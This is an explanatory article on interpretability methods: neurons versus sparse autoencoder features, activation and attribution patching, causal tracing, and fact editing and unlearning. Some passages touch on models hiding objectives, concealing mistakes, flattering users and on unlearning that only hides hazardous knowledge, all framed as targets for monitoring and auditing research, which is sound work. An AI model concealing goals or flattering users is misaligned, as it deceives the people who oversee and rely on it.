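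Research on movement led to a similar conclusion. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys as they reached towards different targets. Each cell fired most for one preferred direction of reach, but also fired, less strongly, for many others. A cell that prefers reaches straight up (90 degrees) fires equally for reaches at 60 and 120 degrees, so its activity can't distinguish the two. A second cell that prefers reaches to the right (0 degrees) fires more at 60 than at 120, so its activity can distinguish them. The first cell does prefer upward reaches, but knowing its preference isn't enough to tell where the arm will go. That information lies in the pattern across many cells, which neuroscientists call a population code.

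### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In artificial networks, the first obstacle was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The most famous one, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Early attempts to catalogue the neurons of language models also had poor results, and Cammarata cites two from 2023. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and when Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small model for interpretability from 0 to 14, the median score was 0.

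Superposition offered an explanation. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a simple example in which two neurons represent five concepts. Activations of (0.5, 0) mean "dog" and (1, 0.5) mean "apple". The first neuron is active for both, so anyone studying it alone would call it polysemantic, although the pair is unambiguous as long as only one concept is present at a time. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, where the company publishes its interpretability research, this scheme can arise in training when each feature is rare in the data. In one tiny network, 400 features had to share 30 neurons.

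*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes one way neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, which is for the network to store concepts along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. With two neurons, one concept might be the direction (1, 1) and the other (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere with each other, but both neurons respond to both concepts.

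A neuron can also look simpler than it is. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers usually label a neuron by reading the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi's group found that these sentences could share an obvious theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. A researcher who used only one dataset would therefore have given such a neuron a convincing but incomplete label.

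Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two more reasons why people moved away from neurons. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. And some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to be spread over many neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found similar evidence in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. It compared the network's neurons with the directions along which the network's activations vary most. The directions gave a more complete account of the network and were easier for people to understand.

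### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its features as overlapping directions, a researcher needs a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. This is what a sparse autoencoder is for. It takes the activations $h$ at one point in the model, turns them into a much longer list $f$, and tries to rebuild the original from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

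ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is one feature's strength, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction, usually fixed at length one. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises total feature activity, so most features stay at zero on any given input. Some newer versions cap the number of active features instead. The model under study doesn't change.

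Suppose the activations of two units are (0.6, 0.8), and the autoencoder has learned three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations perfectly by using 0.6 of the first direction and 0.8 of the second, for a total activity of 1.4, or by using 1.0 of the third alone. The penalty on total activity favours the second option, so the autoencoder has one active feature even though two units are active.

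Whether this is the right description depends on the model. Later layers may treat (0.6, 0.8) as one concept, or two separate concepts may have happened to occur together. The training objective doesn't distinguish these cases, because it rewards short, accurate descriptions of the activations regardless of what later layers do with them.

This is also one reason why different training runs yield different features. Many sets of directions give almost the same score, and the random numbers that an autoencoder starts from affect which set it learns. One run may learn the direction (0.6, 0.8), while another learns the other two. The features also depend on the length of the list. A short list may have one feature for dogs, while a longer one has separate features for several breeds. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the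 same part of the model Llama 3 8B and differing only in their random starting point. About 30% of the features were shared. A feature that appears in one run may still be useful, but it is weak evidence that the model itself has such a part.

Reconstruction is also imperfect, and autoencoders evidently leave out information that the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much a language model's predictions worsened when its later layers received activations rebuilt by the best autoencoders of the time instead of the originals. The predictions usually became about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

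### Grouping features into parcels

One way to manage an unwieldy list of features is to group them. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, borrowed this idea from brain atlases, which divide the cortex into "parcels" with similar activity. They ran three open models on a large collection of tasks, recorded the autoencoder features, and clustered features that responded to the same tasks. They tried between 10 and 300 clusters and chose 270, which scored best on a combination of clustering quality, clear descriptions and lack of overlap. They then gave each parcel a label, such as "Contradiction Analysis". The features in that parcel come from seven different layers, so it isn't in a single place as a parcel of cortex is.

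The parcels passed several checks. Their descriptions predicted which new examples would activate them better than descriptions of random clusters or single neurons did. Suppressing the parcels linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated ones, which is evidence of causal relevance. The parcels also predicted fMRI responses in people listening to stories, with an average correlation of 0.407, against 0.367 for the best of the other methods tested. (Toneva's case of word length is a reason not to read too much into such correlations.)

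The study's results on hallucination show how little one can infer about behaviour from a label. Sun and colleagues compared true and false answers on two sets of questions: TruthfulQA, which plays on common misconceptions, and NQ-Open, which asks plain factual questions. The "Country Identification" parcel was more active in false answers on TruthfulQA but more active in true answers on NQ-Open, by almost exactly the same amount. A monitor that treated activity in this parcel as a warning sign would therefore tend to flag false answers on TruthfulQA and true answers on NQ-Open.

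Sun and colleagues explain the reversal by how the parcels work together. They argue that the model retrieves associations without checking them on TruthfulQA, and fails to coordinate several kinds of retrieval on NQ-Open. This is plausible, but it rests largely on which parcels were active together, and the parcels' names make the explanation easier to give than to test. They group sycophancy with failures to refuse harmful requests because both involve larger differences in parcels related to control than in parcels related to facts. That would fit a model that represents a poem as bad but praises it anyway, though a difference in activity can't establish that this is what happens.

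A detector built from the parcels had an average AUROC of 0.681 for hallucination in the smallest model and 0.840 in a larger one, and about 0.99 for failures to refuse. Adjusting the parcels' activity raised the smallest model's refusal rate on one benchmark of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%. A model that refused everything would also score well on this benchmark, so judging this result requires the refusal rate on harmless requests too.

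### The case for going back to neurons

Some researchers questioned whether autoencoders were necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They used gradients to trace which neurons contributed to an output, without training a second network.

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that the field misread its original evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to produce. A well-known circuit in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to show the model spreading a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads out that combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's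 last layer had been easy to interpret. After some standard improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were.

Cammarata trained versions of the improved image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars, while large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This differs from the superposition hypothesis, which suggests that a network with too few neurons will use the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

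In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes much apparent polysemanticity to neurons that gradually extend to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included. With a broad enough definition of "related", almost any neuron would appear to have one function or a few related ones.

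#### Goodfire's three tests

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more formally in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The researchers first tested sparsity by keeping only the most active neurons for each token and setting the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by only 2.9%. Neurons look most confusing when they are weakly active, so if the model mostly doesn't need that activity, researchers can mostly leave it out of a catalogue of neurons.

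Tigges and colleagues next asked whether a short description could cover what each neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drove a given neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron associated with Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

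The last test was prediction. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it, and the researchers used the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model decided from the description whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of an ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
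- A model wrote new text to activate the neuron, and got stronger responses than any in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is weaker than it sounds because random text rarely mentions Colorado, so a vague label such as "American states" would do well too. The simulation is a better test because it checks whether the described activity can replace the real activity inside the model. New text that activates a neuron more strongly than any natural text is also good evidence against the BERT illusion, at least for strong activations, because the agents weren't limited to one dataset's examples.

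#### How many neurons a model needs

The sparsity figure came from one model. A reply published within weeks, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

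Goodfire's own model looks less sparse when the count includes its shared expert, which is always on. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

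These figures make it harder to get from legible neurons to a legible computation. At 286,000 neurons per token, a 100-token reply would involve more than 28 million activations. The figures are still consistent with the claim that individual neurons are legible, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

### The neuron that adds "John"

On 23 November, Jasmine Shone, who did the work in Anthropic's Fellows programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic published two posts that examine both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream when it does. Most earlier catalogues recorded only what makes a neuron fire. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) also distinguishes explaining how an input activates a neuron from explaining how that activation affects the output, and notes that the two need different kinds of test.

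Many current models use a gated version of the MLP, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h),\qquad \text{addition to the stream}=a\,w$$

Here $h$ is the stream at that token, and $g$, $u$ and $w$ are the neuron's fixed lists of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor determines whether the activation is positive or negative. The neuron can therefore add only a positive or negative multiple of $w$.

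Shone and Dunlap's best example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which pushes the model towards saying "John". It is active when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it has to name John as the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, it looks like a classic polysemantic neuron, since hacking software and the New Testament have nothing obvious in common. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't explain the connection.

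For this neuron the gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds a multiple of $-w$. Shone and Dunlap interpret such additions with the J-lens, an Anthropic method for expressing internal activity in words. Suppose, using invented numbers, that adding $w$ once lowers the score of the word "John" by 0.5, and that the activation is −3. The neuron then raises the score by 1.5. Because softmax turns scores into probabilities exponentially, this multiplies the odds of "John" against any other word by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, if later layers don't change what the neuron added. The arithmetic is the same whether the question was about passwords or the Bible.

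Cammarata gives a similar case. A neuron associated with the Titanic seemed to have several unrelated functions because the tool that labelled it used only the preceding text. The neuron was often active because the next word would be "boat".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input, and the "John" neuron shows why. The figure also depends on reading additions as words, which might not work well for, for example, a neuron that made the model generally more or less certain.

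They also answered the two other objections to neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so an entry in the catalogue still applies a few layers later. Facts did turn out to be spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be distributed and still be readable, much as a direction of reach is in the motor cortex.

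### Detecting and steering with neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried using neurons for practical safety work. They chose neurons from their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their J-lens readings, without training anything on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

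The two results probably differ because steering uses only the neuron's output vector $w$, which is fixed and fairly easy to interpret, while detection depends on when the neuron fires, which is harder to interpret. The "John" neuron should be good for making a model say "John" but very poor at detecting Bible questions.

In other experiments, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also looked at models that had supposedly "unlearned" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This matters for locating behaviours because a fact can stop appearing in a model's answers while the parts that store it remain in place.

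### What a catalogue leaves open

Sceptics mainly object that legible neurons don't yet explain the behaviour people worry about. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). The team meant the behaviour of large models that act as agents in complicated settings and reason at length. Its complaint predates the work by Goodfire and by Shone and Dunlap and covers many methods besides neurons, but neither group shows that it no longer applies. Unlike naming the author of a Gospel, which takes one word, a decision to conceal a mistake may develop over thousands of words.

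In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) wants to answer questions such as whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to, and whether its written reasoning produces its answer or merely justifies one it had already reached. Looking up neurons one by one wouldn't answer either question. Steinhardt, who works at the research organisation Transluce, is one of Arora's co-authors and doesn't object to studying neurons as such. Transluce plans instead to train an AI system on many experiments on the model in question, so that the system can turn such questions into tests.

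For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring and investigating misbehaviour. Lindsey's reasons include the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. The change does not necessarily mean that the team thinks a full catalogue is impossible.

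Some of the disagreement arises because people use "monosemantic" to mean different things. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* separates three criteria for saying that a unit has a single meaning: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, it has a short description, or it plays one causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron, for example, doesn't fire on a coherent set of inputs, but it seems to play one causal role, at least as far as its output goes.

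A catalogue based only on inputs is a collection of recordings, so it doesn't show what the neurons control. A catalogue that includes output vectors also shows what each neuron will add whenever it is active, which no recording from a brain cell can show. Suppose a neuron adds "wonderful". If it is active while the model reviews a weak poem, it pushes towards praise, but its effect may be tiny next to those of thousands of other neurons, or a later layer may cancel it. The catalogue also doesn't show why the neuron was active. The cause could be the user's hopes or a phrase in the poem.

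Switching the neuron off might not show whether its entry is correct either. If many neurons contribute to the same word, as they do with facts, the model could still call the poem wonderful without this one, even though the neuron had been doing what its entry describes.

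## Swapping activity between two inputs

Switching a neuron off removes everything it contributes, including contributions unrelated to the behaviour under study. Activation patching is more selective. A researcher runs the network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another input. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, that difference must account for any change in the activations, and therefore in the output.

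### Patching step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". These share a language, a grammar and a type of question, and differ only in the landmark. A basic experiment has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Louvre is in" and the researcher records its output.
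3. In the patched run, the model reads "The Louvre is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one part's output, such as that of one layer's MLP at the landmark, with the value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. To measure the result, researchers often take the model's score for "Rome" (its logit, the number that goes into the final softmax) and subtract its score for "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, turn this logit difference, $LD$, into a recovery score:

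$$\text{recovery}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the preference for "Rome" is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 after patching. The recovery is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4, so the patch reverses 75% of the drop. Repeating this for every layer, head or neuron shows which ones matter. The percentages needn't add up to 100, because an early part often has its effect through later ones, and the same effect is then counted for both.

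The parts that patching locates depend on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate the parts that represent the language. Contrasting "in the city of" with "in the country of" would locate the parts that select which fact to recall. Patching does not reveal anything the two prompts have in common. To study flattery, a researcher might state in one prompt that the user wrote the poem and in the other that the user found it in a magazine. Patching could then find the parts that represent the user's stake in the answer, but it would probably miss the parts that evaluate the poem, because the poem is the same in both prompts.

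No brain experiment can replay an exact internal state like this. An experimenter would have to record every cell while a person read one sentence, then set every cell to its recorded value while the person read another.

### Restoring and corrupting

The experiment above puts clean activity from one part of the network into a corrupted run to see whether the answer "Rome" comes back. This is called denoising, and it tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. A researcher can also do the reverse, called noising, by putting the part's activity from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum run to see whether the model stops answering "Rome". This tests whether the part is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

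Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to explain why restoring activity and corrupting it can give different results. Suppose a model flatters only if it represents both that the poem is the user's own and that the user hopes for praise. Restoring either piece alone does nothing, because the other is still missing, while corrupting either one stops the flattery. Now suppose that either piece is enough. Restoring one brings the flattery back, but corrupting one has no effect, because the other is still there. A researcher who only restored activity, or only corrupted it, would miss both pieces in one of these two cases.

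Restoring also favours parts that come late in a computation. In another of their examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output recovers "Prize" because the clean value already includes the effect of the head. Restoring the head alone doesn't work if "Peace" is corrupted too. Corrupting would identify the head, the neuron and both word embeddings.

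Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of corrupting a part equals the effect of restoring it plus an interaction, which measures how much the part's influence depends on the state of the rest of the network. In the numerical example, restoring the part raised the preference by 3 points, from −1 to 2. If corrupting the same part in the clean run lowers the preference from 3 to 2, the effect of corruption is 1 and the interaction is 1 − 3 = −2. A negative interaction means that the rest of the clean run partly makes up for the loss, as in self-repair, while a positive one means that the part matters more when the rest is intact.

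The interaction is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, or when the later layers respond almost linearly. In GPT-2 small, swapping in either direction gave almost the same ranking of attention heads (rank correlation 0.996) on a grammar task whose prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On a task about completing a range of years, whose prompts were less similar, the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL. A list of the most important heads for that task would therefore depend mostly on the direction of the swap.

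### A faster approximation

Exact patching takes one run per part for every pair of prompts, so a model with a million neurons would need a million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses gradients, which measure how much the output score would change per unit of a very small change in each activation. A single backward pass, the calculation that networks also use in training, gives the gradient for every part. The estimated effect of a patch is the activation difference times the gradient:

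$$\hat\Delta=(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $m$ is the output score, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.5 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, and the gradient is 0.8. The estimate is (2 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 1.2. If the score rises linearly with the activation, an exact patch would also give 1.2.

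But suppose the neuron instead feeds a later unit that stays off until the neuron's activation passes 1, then adds 2 points to the score for each further increase of 1. At 0.5, a tiny change would not switch the later unit on, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching estimates no effect. An exact patch would move the activation to 2 and raise the score by 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 points, so attribution patching would miss an important neuron.

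Similar problems occur in real models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of failure that made the method overlook parts that mattered. They proposed fixes for both, but even without them the method outperformed the other fast alternatives they tried.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. One standard task they used gives a model a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one attention head more than fourfold. The head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who checked only attribution patching's top 20 would have missed it.

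Across models and tasks, the average error on the five most important parts ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. It was between 42% and 69% in the five models tested on recalling facts. Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change, which nobody could have predicted from the patched part alone.

Zhang and Wang's correction accounts for how the gradient changes as the activation moves. It adds $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the estimate, where $\delta$ is the activation difference and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6% on a number task in Gemma-2-2B, but only from 53.2% to 50.5% on facts in Llama-3.1-8B. On the John and Mary task in the small model Pythia-410M, the correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced that error to 18%.

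*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error in GPT-2, and uses exact patches on a small number of components to correct the other estimates. In some models, though, the approximation may be of little use. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in two models that control robots. In one of them, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.089, too low to distinguish from chance. When the direction in an instruction was altered, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect than for any other change, but the exact effect was negative.

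Researchers usually use attribution patching as a screen, then run full activation patching on the highest-scoring parts. This catches parts that were scored too high, but not parts that were scored too low, since those are never selected for the second step.

### Causal tracing and the peak in the middle layers

Stored facts provide the best-known test of whether locating something in a network helps to control it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a version of patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise instead of a different word. They added the noise to the subject's embeddings, such as those of "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of", then restored clean activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise reduced the probability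 of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The tracing effect is how much restoring the clean activations raises that probability.

Meng's group found that average MLP effects were strongest in the early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They concluded that these MLPs recall the fact. This made factual memory look fairly compact, but later experiments showed that how compact it looks depends a good deal on the method.

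Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of facts, and compared adding noise with swapping in another subject. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times higher than the peak from swapping subjects. They suspect that noise puts the network into a state it never encounters in normal use, so that restoring a layer partly repairs damage that has nothing to do with the fact.

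Their evidence comes from the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. Certain heads normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name and copy it to the output. After a name swap, they worked the same way but attended to the other name. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, 26% on one and 21% on the other. Restoring a group of earlier heads brought back all of the preference for the correct name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible but don't dismiss results from noise, which gave the less concentrated pattern in some arithmetic tasks.

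The choice of corrupted prompt also affects how closely the results of restoring and corrupting agree. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.919 between the two when the corrupted prompt exchanged the names, and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. Unrelated names change more of the network's activity, so they can reveal more of the relevant parts, but they also make each part's score depend more on the others.

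#### Measuring the output

Meng's group measured probability, which exaggerates some effects and hides others. Adding 2 to the logit of the right answer multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.1% to about 0.7%, but a probability of 30% to about 76%. The same contribution therefore looks negligible in the first case and decisive in the second. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment with swapped subjects, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. The conclusion that facts are recalled mainly at the last subject token was therefore much stronger when they measured probability.

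Measuring probability can also miss parts that work against the right answer. If corruption has already reduced that answer's probability to 3%, restoring a harmful part can lower it by at most 3 percentage points. Logit difference has no such floor, which is one reason both guides recommend it over probability.

The logit difference can also be misleading. If a patch damages the model so that it gives both cities the same logit, the logit difference goes from −1 to 0 and the recovery score is (0 + 1) / 4 = 25%, even though the patch has restored no information about the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately.

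#### Patching several layers at once

Meng's group restored several adjacent layers at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the same layers one by one and summing the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect of restoring the layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. The layers may work together, or a wide window may block corrupted information that would otherwise flow back in. Either way, a peak "at layer 16" refers to a group of layers, and the effect at any single layer was fairly weak.

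Combined effects can also be smaller than expected. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that corrupting all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task reduced the preference for the right name less than corrupting only the 26 heads in the known circuit. So even exact scores for individual parts don't determine what a group of them will do.

### Editing facts where tracing finds them

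If the middle MLPs store facts, they should be good places to change facts. Meng's group built an editing method, ROME, on this idea. It changes $W_2$, the matrix that converts an MLP's neuron activations into its addition to the residual stream, by adding a product of two lists of numbers:

$$W_2'=W_2+u\,k^{\top}$$

The edit changes the MLP's output by $u\,(k\cdot x)$, where $x$ is the vector of neuron activations. The method chooses $k$ to match the subject and $u$ to make the model give the new answer. If the subject is the Space Needle, $k\cdot x$ might be 1 for the Space Needle and 0.02 for the Eiffel Tower, so the edit adds all of $u$ in the first case and almost none of it in the second.

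ROME worked well, which seemed to support the tracing results. But Meng's group had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether the tracing effect and the success of editing also matched for individual facts. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, then used ROME at each of those layers to insert a false answer, such as "Sweden" for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

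At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing effects peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, well outside the usual editing range, but editing layer 6 still worked.

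This first comparison left little variation for tracing to explain, because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues largely addressed this weakness by trying four editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

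The relationship was strongest when the researchers made the editing problem as similar to tracing as possible, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the true answer anyway. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer. The main result also held for a second model, a second set of facts, and a method that located facts by setting activations to zero.

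Tracing had some practical value. Meng's group found that ROME worked better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens, as tracing had suggested. But tracing did not identify the best layer to edit for a particular fact.

### Removing facts from a known location

Perhaps tracing finds the wrong places, and a better method would also improve editing. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing the location themselves. They studied unlearning, in which further training is supposed to make a model forget some information and keep the rest, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct. The models had to forget a tenth of the facts in 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, which neither model could have learned earlier.

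In the first experiment, three existing localisation methods each picked the 10% of MLP neurons that seemed most relevant to the facts, and unlearning changed only those neurons' output vectors. Choosing neurons at random balanced forgetting and retention better than any of the three methods. In Llama the advantage over the best method was tiny (0.529 against 0.525 on the main measure), and in two of three follow-ups that method scored slightly higher on the same measure. In OLMo2 the gap was larger (0.582 against 0.542).

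In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues controlled where each model learned some of its facts. They first trained the model only on the facts it was meant to keep. They then picked a random 10% of the neurons and taught the model the remaining facts by changing only those neurons' output vectors. Finally, they made the model unlearn these facts, either by changing the same vectors, which simulates a perfect localisation method, or by changing the output vectors of a different random 10% of neurons.

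The table gives the averages over five repetitions. The score is the area under a curve of retention against forgetting, and higher is better.

| Unlearning method | Llama, planted location | Llama, other location | OLMo2, planted location | OLMo2, other location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
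| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the location made no clear difference with any of the four methods. A second measure, which compared forgetting at the point where general performance had dropped by 5%, gave the same result. Every p-value was above 0.3, so differences of this size would often arise by chance. The differences were also very small, which matters because high p-values alone wouldn't prove that the two locations are equally good. A smaller replication with invented personal records, such as phone numbers, gave 0.482 for the planted location and 0.473 for the other.

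These methods train on a model's final outputs or on activity in one layer, which might do little to favour changes at the planted location. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained the MLP outputs at every layer to match those of the model that had never learned the facts. Changing the other neurons matched those outputs about as closely as changing the planted ones.

The set-up was artificial, because ordinary training changes all of a model's weights and doesn't confine a fact to a tenth of its neurons. The experiment also covered only MLPs. But confining the facts should have made their location matter more, so localisation seems unlikely to help more with facts that a model has learned in the usual way.

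### Carrying information and accepting a change

Hase and colleagues' own explanation is that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing shows where information about a fact flows through the activations when the model processes a particular prompt. Editing depends on where someone can change the weights to alter the answer, and the changed weights will affect every later input.

The residual stream may explain how the answers can differ. Suppose layers 5 to 9 together add 3 points in favour of "Seattle" over "Paris". An edit to layer 15 that adds 5 points in favour of "Paris" changes the answer without altering anything in layers 5 to 9. An edit to layer 3 could do the same if its addition remained in the stream until the end. Hase and colleagues offer this idea as a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." It can't be a complete explanation,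 because each layer depends on receiving suitable input from the ones before it. But it fits with Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts are spread over many neurons, and with the success of optimised edits at randomly chosen attention heads.

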